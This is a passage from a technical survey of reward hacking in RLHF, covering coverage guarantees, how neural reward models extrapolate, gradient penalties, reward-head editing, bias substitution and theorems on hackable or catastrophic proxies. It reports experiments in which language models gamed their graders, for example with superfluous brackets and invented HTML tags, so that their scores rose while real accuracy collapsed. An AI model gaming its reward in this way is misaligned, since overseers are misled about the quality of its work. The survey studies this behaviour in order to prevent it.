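Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, doubt that a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage. They cite an earlier RLHF experiment in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the starting policy's exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They also consider using Gemma-7B-it to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 nats between the two models. They conclude that the coverage coefficient in their pessimistic guarantee "probably explodes" in realistic cases.

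These figures compare probabilities of whole texts, while the bound for linear rewards depends on average features. Answer D never appears in the data, so its probability ratio is infinite, yet the uncertainty in its score is only 0.04. Extreme ratios therefore don't prove that coverage is poor in feature space. But D is well covered because the reward is linear and uses very few features. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, √(p/n) is 0.29 before we multiply by C/γ and the coverage coefficient.

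Ye and colleagues propose collecting new comparisons during training. One policy optimises the current reward estimate, and a second is chosen to maximise the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards. People then compare the two policies' answers. For linear rewards, this uncertainty is proportional to √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the policies' average features, and each comparison adds to Σ_D in the direction where it was weakest. In the example with eigenvalues of 1,000 and 10, another 990 comparisons along the second axis would reduce the error bound there from 0.316 to 0.032. The number of independent directions is finite, so the uncertainty cannot stay high indefinitely.

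They could not compute this uncertainty for a neural network, so in their experiment the second policy returned the best of four answers. After three rounds, the model beat one trained on a fixed dataset in 78% of comparisons, according to the preference model that had labelled the training data. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 was the judge, its win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data model. The experiment supports collecting fresh data but doesn't test whether seeking out uncertain directions helps.

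### Learned features

The ellipsoid also requires known, fixed features. Developers often train the whole reward model, so the preference data shape the features as well as the final weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, but fix the features to simplify the analysis.

Their extension to nonlinear rewards adds a term to the error bound that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the parameters change. This term does not shrink with more data, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. They show that, with unlimited data, the true parameters minimise the training loss even when the reward is nonlinear. But other parameters may fit the compared answers equally well and score other answers differently.

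A missing feature is worse than a poorly covered one because more comparisons can't correct the error it causes. If the features don't distinguish a genuine citation from an invented one, two answers that differ only in this respect have the same score and the same uncertainty. More comparisons shrink that uncertainty, but the two scores remain equal because no direction in the feature space corresponds to the difference.

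Developers can keep the features fixed by freezing the hidden layers and training only the final one. They can then compute Σ_D and find which final-layer weights the data determine least, but the true reward must still be linear in the frozen features. For a fully trained network, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximate forms of pessimism, such as a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Such a penalty may work well, but it gives a lower bound on the true reward only if it exceeds the proxy's overestimate for the policy the optimiser selects.

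## Do these conditions carry over to neural reward models?

The ray test for quadratic proxies relies on the fact that a parabola turns only once, and the eigenvalue condition relies on the curvature being the same everywhere. Neural networks in general have neither property. A function of two variables shows how badly the tests can then go wrong:

f(x, y) = x − (y − x²)².

Along any straight line on which x changes, the term −x⁴ eventually outweighs the other terms and f falls. On a vertical line x is constant, and the term −y² has the same effect. So f has a maximum on every straight line. On the parabola y = x², however, the squared term is zero and f = x, which grows without limit. Someone who tested every straight line would wrongly conclude that this proxy has an upper bound.

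An optimiser would easily find the curve. Gradient ascent from the origin stays close to the parabola, so the score is about 9 at t = 1,000 and about 90 at t = 1,000,000.

The curvature at a single point is no better a guide. At (0, −1) the eigenvalues of the Hessian are −4 and −2, so the quadratic approximation there has a maximum, although f has none. At the origin the approximation is x − y², which increases without bound along the x-axis, but f never exceeds 0.47 on that axis.

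### Networks made of linear pieces

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Everything else in a simple ReLU network is linear, so once we know which units output zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs for which the same units output zero form a region with flat sides. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ such regions, so it consists of finitely many linear pieces.

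Ray tests are enough for such a network. If the score has no upper limit, it has none on at least one piece. The test for linear proxies then gives a ray that stays inside that piece, and the score rises at a constant rate along it.

We can find the final slope in a direction v by setting the network's biases (the constants each layer adds) to zero and computing its output at v. This works because the biases matter less and less at the input tv as t grows, so the score divided by t approaches the bias-free output. The score has a ceiling exactly when this output is zero or negative for every v. Checking every v is hard for much the same reason as checking copositivity, since 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on–off patterns.

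A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear along any direction, but it may do so only far from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that along any direction v from the origin, the slope of the trained network at the point tv approaches a constant, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps from a random start. Training in this regime is equivalent to kernel regression, a linear method with fixed features.

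Reward models have many layers and learn from comparisons, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But Xu and colleagues found the same behaviour in ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths. A straight line fitted to the predictions outside the training range always explained more than 99% of their variance.

This is a problem when the true reward is curved. In the earlier example, the true reward for x caveats was x − x²/10. Suppose a ReLU network learns this curve well from answers with up to four caveats, then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at four, which is 0.2. At 100 caveats, the proxy reward is 21.6 and the true reward is −900.

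Even when the true reward is linear, a neural reward model extrapolates reliably only if its training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a ReLU network recovers a linear target everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature was constant in training or when some features had only one sign. Linear models need less coverage because data along a direction v also determine the slope along −v, whereas a ReLU network can have unrelated slopes in the two directions.

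Other networks can behave differently. Kim (2025) shows in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that a network trained only on inputs very far from the origin can be quadratic near it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested a network built from GELUs, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU and are used in many language models. The network diverged on both sides, although a single GELU levels off on one side and keeps rising on the other.

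### A normalised state and a linear head

Transformer reward models usually differ from these simple networks in a way that makes a ceiling easy to prove. Before the last layer, many transformers rescale the final hidden state u, a vector with d entries, so that its length is √d. They then multiply each entry by a learned gain, and the reward head takes a weighted sum. If a is the vector of head weights times gains, and û the rescaled state, the score is a·û. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

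|r̂| ≤ √d‖a‖.

Some versions also subtract the mean or add a fixed vector, which changes the bound by at most a constant. No text can score above this limit, whatever the earlier layers do. The bound holds along every path, including the parabola.

But this upper bound is far above typical scores. With d = 4,096 and ‖a‖ = 1, the bound is 64, whereas the score would have a standard deviation of only 1 if û pointed in a random direction. An optimiser could therefore raise the score by about 64 standard deviations before reaching the bound. We also can't tell from the bound how quickly high scores become rare under the reference policy, which determines how much a KL limit can help.

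Normalisation inside a network has a similar effect. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) show that, in the NTK regime, one normalising layer anywhere in a network keeps its output, averaged over random initialisations, bounded for every training set. Without normalisation, some finite training set makes this average grow without limit. They also trained small ReLU networks on points from a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Outside the range of the training data, the networks without normalisation continued the local trend, while the normalised ones levelled off.

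The size of their bound is less reassuring. The printed formula grows only with the square root of the largest label, which can't be right for very large labels, because the trained network's average output is proportional to the labels. A standard kernel argument gives

|average output| ≤ y_max√(nC/λ),

where y_max is the largest label in absolute value, n the number of examples, C the largest value of the kernel and λ the smallest eigenvalue of its matrix on the training data. Since λ cannot exceed C, the bound for 10,000 examples is at least 100 times the largest label.

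Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound holds for all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well. The same is true of the formula for transformers, because its bound, √d‖a‖, is limited only by the size of the head's weights.

For text, scores have a ceiling even without normalisation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 1,000 tokens per text, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Because that number is finite, any score has a maximum (the ceiling), the exploitation gap has a maximum (the cap), and the true reward has a minimum (the floor).

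Knowing only that they exist is therefore of little use, since a limit of 100 caveats in the example gives a floor of −900. For neural reward models, it is more useful to know how large the gap can become within the distance an optimiser actually covers.

### Local bounds from slope and curvature

We can answer this question near a given starting point if we know how steep the error is there and how fast it can bend. Let e = r̂ − r* be the error, g the length of its gradient at the start, and κ an upper limit on its curvature in any direction. After a distance s along a straight line, the slope of the error is at most g + κs. Adding up the slopes gives the second-order Taylor inequality:

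gap ≤ gs + ½κs².

With g = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.11 after one unit of distance, 2 after 10 units and 110 after 100. The slope accounts for most of this bound at short distances, and the curvature accounts for most of it at long ones.

The inequality also gives a safe distance. If the proxy rises steadily by 0.5 per unit, the true gain is at least 0.4s − 0.01s². This lower bound peaks at 4 when s = 20 and falls to zero at s = 40. Beyond that point the true reward may still be above its starting value, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

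Preference data can limit g in the directions it covers. The curvature limit is harder to justify, because it applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and the true reward could curve between any two answers that people have compared in ways the comparisons don't show. A ReLU proxy has no finite κ, because its slope jumps where two pieces meet. For these networks we can instead limit the slope on every piece, which gives a gap proportional to s.

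### Flat optima and the accuracy of the reward model

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the Taylor inequality to connect exploitation with sharp peaks. Their method subtracts a penalty from the average proxy reward, proportional to the squared length of that average's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward.

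Their argument has three steps and starts from the known tendency of such a penalty to find flat maxima. First, they assume that the weights determine an average action, to which the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed covariance. Small changes to the weights then shift the average action, so a maximum that is flat in the weights is also flat in the actions.

Second, a flat maximum can't have a steep slope nearby. Suppose that moving a distance r in any direction costs at most ε in proxy reward, and that κ now limits the proxy's curvature. By the Taylor inequality, a step of length r straight downhill costs at least r‖∇r̂‖ − ½κr². Therefore

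‖∇r̂‖ ≤ ε/r + ½κr.

For ε = 0.02, κ = 1 and r = 0.2, the slope is at most 0.2. This bound applies to the reward averaged over the policy's noise. To bound the reward itself, we have to add κ times the average length of the noise, which can be large. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per dimension has an average length of about 6.4.

Third, they assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If two outputs lie within δ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ. A proxy that separates them by more than m, where m is larger than Lδ, must be wrong about the pair. If the policy produces such pairs with probability p, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

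2(σ(m) − σ(Lδ))²p.

With m = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. A flat maximum makes such pairs rare.

This result proves that sharpness implies error, so removing sharpness removes one source of error, but it doesn't guarantee that flat optima are accurate. A proxy that slopes gently in the wrong direction has no sharp pairs and can still mislead the optimiser. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima. They also note that a language model's actions don't lie in a continuous space with an obvious distance between them.

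The second step also has a gap. The proof gives an upper bound on the radius r in action space, but a useful bound on the slope requires a lower bound on r. To a first approximation, this lower bound would come from the direction in which the policy's average action responds least to its weights.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In one, small Qwen2.5 models answered school maths questions, and another small language model that had the correct answers graded the responses. In another, models followed general instructions, and GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The table gives accuracy on the maths questions and the win rate against reference answers on the instructions, both in per cent.

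| Training | Maths, 0.5B model | Maths, 1.5B model | Instructions, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 59.2 |

Without a penalty, the larger maths model lost almost all its ability while its grades rose. Models confused the grader with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. In the smaller model, the gradient norm increased as the hacking began, so it could serve as a warning sign when the true reward is unavailable. However, a flat region where the proxy is wrong would not trigger this warning.

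The gradient penalty helped even when a fixed rule checked the maths answers and their format. It raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%, although the model followed the required format slightly less well. The penalty increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the answers.

Resetting the reference policy to the current policy at intervals is an indirect way to reach flatter regions. On a summarisation task with a gold reward, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Within each interval, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss fell together once the reward had stabilised. But resets made no real difference for one of the four models (82.0% against 82.5%). In the instruction experiments, they did slightly better than the gradient penalty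 when the reward model was most accurate.

### Editing the reward head

The gradient penalty changes the policy's training but not the reward model. If developers know which features the reward model overvalues, they can also correct the model directly, since its final layer is linear. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this without further training.

They start with pairs that consist of a good answer and a flawed one of similar length and structure. For each type of flaw, they select the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer. They average the differences between the two hidden states, flawed minus good, and treat the result as a hacking direction. If P is the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the edited head is

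w_new = w − cPw,

where c is the strength of the edit. Along any direction v in that space, the new slope is (1 − c)w·v. At c = 1 the score ignores the direction, and above 1 it penalises what it used to reward.

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers, many of them to legal and policy questions, covering 13 types of flaw. Before editing, the eight reward models they tested preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but results were much worse for some types of flaw. One model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer lacked the appropriate caveats.

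For each reward model, they edited out three or four of the types on which it did worst. On these types, the preference for good answers rose from 62% to 86% on average, while the better of two fine-tuning methods reached 70%. The paper's summary reports a smaller gain of 21.1 points and improvement on the remaining types for all eight models, but the detailed results show a mean gain of about 24 points and small declines on the remaining types for three models.

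On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, mean accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, and one model accounted for about half of the gain. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench when they chose c, so this is not fully independent evidence. Some abilities declined, with one model's accuracy on code falling from 44% to 37% and another's on maths from 36% to 29%.

The hacking directions seem to combine several features. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction by comparing long and short good answers, and this direction overlapped substantially with the hacking directions. Removing the style direction alone lowered the preference for good answers on the target types by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of each hacking direction raised that preference by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking direction raised it by 16.7.

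The strengths Liu and colleagues selected were all above 1, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited model penalises its hacking directions. At c = 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as steep as the original reward. This can help on pairs where the good answer is always the one without the flaw, but an optimiser can go much further in the opposite direction. They did not train any policy against the edited models.

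### How a correction can shift the problem

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why a corrected reward model can do well on a benchmark but badly under optimisation. Features of text are correlated, so reducing the pressure on one feature also changes others.

In the earlier Gaussian model, subtracting Δθ from the proxy's weights changes the tilted policy's average features by −ΣΔθ/τ, so it also shifts the features correlated with the ones we removed. The true reward changes by −1/τ times the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the removed part of the score.

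Suppose the features are length, confident tone and accuracy, each with a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and more accurate (0.3), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. People care only about accuracy, but the proxy gives all three features a weight of 1. At τ = 1, removing the weight on length has the following effects.

| Average shift from the reference policy | Original proxy | Weight on length removed |
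|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The answers become shorter, as intended, but they also become more confident and less accurate. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but removing the reward for length lets confidence rise. Weaker optimisation alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward falls from 0.81 to 0.71, so the edited proxy is also worse at equal KL divergence.

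Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a real model when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a learned reward with a penalty on length. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible.

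The experiment does not show why accuracy fell. Stated confidence increased only slightly, and shorter answers may have been less accurate for other reasons. Flattery, which the penalty might also have encouraged, did not change significantly, even though flattering replies were shorter in other data. In about 14,000 replies by eight models to people describing personal conflicts, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter.

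Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such failures. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy, with the same proxy, correction, true reward and test answers. Every score computed from those answers is therefore the same in all four, even if the testers know the true reward. Yet after optimisation, the correction raises the true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two. The tests can't distinguish these cases because the fixed answers contain no information about how features vary together under each reference policy.

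This objection applies to HARVE's main results, which are rankings of fixed pairs. They show that the edited models make fewer mistakes on those pairs, but not that a policy trained against the edited models would be better. Lamparth and colleagues tested a related method that removes unwanted directions found by linear probes. Under best-of-n selection, it improved the outcome for four of five reward models and made it worse for the fifth.

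Another published method, a statistical adjustment, reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n selects among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four of the strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers.

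Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 published works they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend optimising policies against the reward model before and after the correction, using at least two different reference policies, and then comparing the true reward, length, confidence and flattery of the outputs. This test can still miss a shift to a feature that nobody measured, and it requires a trustworthy estimate of the true reward on the optimised outputs.

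## Is any imperfect proxy safe under unlimited optimisation?

No known correction makes a reward model exact, so it matters whether an imperfect proxy can be safe however hard a system optimises it. Several theorems imply that it usually can't, but they depend on strong assumptions about the policies, the errors and the optimiser.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

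Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J*(π′) < J*(π),

where Ĵ is the return under the proxy and J* the return under the true reward. Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreements.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

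That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. The first policy has the higher proxy reward (1 versus 0.9) but the lower true reward (1 versus 1.9).

The paper's main theorem shows that this happens in every finite Markov decision process if the policy set has volume, meaning that it contains a policy together with all small variations on it. A proxy is then unhackable only if it is constant over the set or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. Discarding poor or highly random policies doesn't help, because the policies within a fixed distance of the best return still have volume, and so do the policies that choose some action in each state with probability at least 0.99.

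The proof is easiest to see in terms of visit frequencies, where returns are linear. As in the stopping rule described earlier, let θ be the angle between the projected reward vectors R̂ and R*, here scaled to length 1. Now move a policy in the direction v = R̂ − R*. The two returns change at the rates

v·R̂ = 1 − cos θ and v·R* = −(1 − cos θ).

If the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is not zero, there is a direction in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. From a policy in the interior of the set, a small step in any direction stays within the set, so the policies at the start and end of a step in that direction form a hackable pair. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

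The same calculation shows that the definition requires only a little harm. The true reward falls by sin(θ/2) for each unit of distance along v, or 0.009 when θ is 1°. A policy that moved one unit along the proxy vector instead would gain 0.9998 in true reward.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the theorem implies that a non-constant unhackable proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A proxy can therefore rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

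But fully optimising this proxy leads to the best answer. Tilted policies and best-of-n are also safe at every strength, because the true reward never decreases as the proxy score increases. So optimising a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily do harm, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also says its definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change.

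### Finite sets of policies

If only finitely many policies are available, a companion theorem shows that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof constructs one by gradually rotating the reward vector until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The resulting proxy ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

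*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit frequencies don't all lie on one line. On a line, the return is a linear function of position, so unless it is constant, it ranks the policies in one order or the exact reverse. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that doesn't tie them ranks them either correctly or in reverse.

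The paper also proves the main theorem without assuming that returns are linear. This proof compares the gradients of the two returns at each policy. Unless they point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. The argument also covers errors in a world model, which is a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. But even a finite policy set does not guarantee that a safe imperfect world model exists.

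### How much information does a safe proxy need?

The definition of hackability does not distinguish a proxy with one slight error from one that is mostly wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable optimiser can use it safely.

In their model, designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, and picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

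- An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot with an untrained control network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- An uninformed reward contains no information about what people want, but a capable agent maximises it. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary score.

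They study cases where the uninformed reward leads to much worse results than the uninformed policy, and call performance below some threshold V between the two catastrophic. If the optimiser reaches V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits.

Here q is the average true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability p is the highest probability, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

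A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach the outcomes in only one of them. The designers don't know which, so the outcome the proxy ranks highest in every group has to be reasonably likely to be good. In the model, the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others.

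A preference label contains at most one bit, so a proxy based only on such labels would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, a large but not absurd number. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, they treat an outcome as the full record of what the agent will observe, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But for the bracket to reach one terabyte at V = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. They don't estimate p or q for any real system.

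Independence is the most questionable assumption. If the true reward is linear in 4,096 known features, 4,096 16-bit weights (65,536 bits) are enough to score every possible output. A second theorem allows clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a cluster. If a cluster is as broad as "the power grid keeps running", a capable agent can nearly always reach it, so p is close to 1 and the bound in the example drops to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that clusters won't help much, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same environments, which is implausible for broad clusters.

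They also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget that beats the best uninformed policy at some level of optimisation pressure. The agent in this theorem is a tilted policy whose reference is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The theorem requires that some of these policies are at least sometimes better than others. The result fits the earlier finding that a weak tilt raises the true reward if the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated under the reference policy, since a proxy needs very little information to have a small positive correlation. However, the theorem only shows that a good proxy and a good level of pressure exist, not how to find them or how large the gain is.

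### Proxies that are almost always right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) construct proxies that pass demanding accuracy tests and still lead to the worst possible outcome. They call a proxy catastrophic if the average true value falls to its minimum as optimisation becomes unlimited, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states nonzero probability.

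In a finite world where no state is perfect, one wrong score is enough to make a proxy unsafe under unlimited optimisation. One example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible states. The proxy scores three of them correctly but gives the highest score to the state in which two trains crash.

| State | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
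| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so a test would have to rule out even an error rate of one in a million. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must usually be wrong about all of those and one more. This offers limited reassurance, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser fails. A proxy that scores the crash as highly as a perfect state doesn't meet that definition, but some optimisers will still choose the crash.

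The damage also depends on how far optimisation goes. Suppose the reference policy causes a crash once in a thousand cases and is equally likely to choose each of the other three states. Tilting it towards the flawed proxy gives these results.

| Penalty strength τ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
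| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

Moderate optimisation therefore helps, even though the proxy is catastrophic in the limit.

In a continuous world, Cross and colleagues allow the proxy to differ from the true value by more than a small tolerance, but only with a small probability. However strict this test is, a proxy with a narrow spike at the worst state can pass it and still be catastrophic. Limiting the proxy's slope hardly helps to exclude such spikes when there are many dimensions. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, a cone-shaped bump of height 1 and radius 0.5 has a slope of only 2, yet it occupies less than 10⁻⁶⁹ of the volume, so random tests would essentially never land on it.

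The third construction, unlike the earlier proxies, includes every attribute that people care about. The proxy increases with each attribute but trades them off differently from true utility. Fully optimising such a proxy yields at least the lowest true utility on the Pareto frontier, the set of points where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Suppose there are two non-negative attributes, a and b, with a² + b² at most 100, and true utility is 2a + b. The highest possible utility is 22.4. Fully optimising a + 2b yields 17.9, and the worst proxy of this kind yields 10, at a = 0 and b = 10. The lowest possible utility is 0, so including every attribute prevents the worst outcome in this example.

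Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They consider the spiked proxy unnatural and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the reward models that training produces.

### Errors that are harmless or even helpful

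The effect of an error also depends on the initial policy and on how the algorithm shifts probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies policy gradient training for a single prompt, with exact gradients and a softmax policy, which turns a number for each output (its logit) into a probability. In the simplest version, where every output has its own independent feature, each logit changes at the rate

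π(y) × (r̂(y) − average proxy reward).

The two factors correspond to two kinds of harmless error. If an output's proxy reward is below the initial average, its logit falls throughout training, because the average only rises. How far below the average it scores then makes little difference, unless the output is actually one of the best. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because π(y) is tiny.

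This second kind of protection weakens with time. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, features have length 1, and we want the policy trained on the flawed proxy to stay within 1% of the policy trained on the true reward, measured by total variation distance. The paper's bound guarantees this up to time 1 if the misjudged outputs start with a combined probability of at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. Up to time 2, the limit is 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Each further unit of time lowers the limit by a factor of about 22,000, so the bound gives no protection under unlimited optimisation.

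Some errors in a proxy reward speed up learning. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at first, training on the true reward moved nearly all the probability to it and then stalled. With a proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

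This helpful proxy is hackable. A policy that always gives the mediocre output gets a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of −1. A policy that gives the best output 1% of the time and a bad one otherwise gets −0.98 on both, so the proxy ranks the far worse policy higher. Conversely, multiplying all true rewards by 0.01 leaves every ranking unchanged but makes this kind of training 100 times slower.

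The same effect appeared when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two formatting constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit (half the reward for each constraint) could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. Both reward schemes tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy. In some cases, partial credit worked better even though one constraint started out much easier.

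The theory is less successful at predicting which reward model will work best. The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the gain in a gold reward. The correlation usually improved when the accuracy measure ignored misrankings in which the worse answers still scored below the policy's average, but it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

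### Which assumptions can a practical bound drop?

A practical bound doesn't need to rule out every reversal, only large ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and both differences in return exceed ε. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, δ the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions for the next state, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rearranging the paper's result shows that no such pair exists if

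ε ≥ δH(H − 1)/(1 + δ(H − 1)).

For δ = 0.001 and H = 10, the right-hand side is 0.09, while returns can reach 10. For H = 100, it is 9, and returns can reach 100. A small error can therefore cause only small reversals over short horizons, but the bound grows faster than the horizon.

A similar bound holds for reward errors. Suppose the proxy is wrong by at most e for every state and action. Each policy's proxy return then differs from its true return by at most eH. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, the two differences sum to more than 2ε. That sum can't exceed 2eH, so ε must be below eH. This argument covers all policies and unlimited optimisation, but it needs an error limit that holds everywhere. The catastrophic railway proxy has an error of 1 in one state, so e = 1 and the bound is useless there.

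For that proxy, a useful bound has to restrict the policies instead. With more than two possible outputs, the tilted policies for a given proxy form a curve that has no volume in the space of all policies, so the hackability theorem doesn't apply to them. In the railway example, the true reward is still above its starting value at τ = 0.1, although the full policy set includes a policy that always causes a crash. Limiting the policy's distance from the reference policy also restricts the policies, and it can work without a cap on the error in every state if large errors are rare enough under the reference policy.

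## How much protection does a KL limit give?

A policy that stays close to the reference policy cannot very often produce outputs that are rare under the reference policy. The amount of error it can exploit with K nats of divergence depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy.

### Light-tailed errors

Let e = r̂ − r*, shifted so that its average under the reference policy is zero. Its average under a policy π is then the exploitation gap. For any u > 0, we can compare π with the reference policy reweighted by exp(ue). KL divergence is never negative, so the divergence of π from this reweighted policy gives

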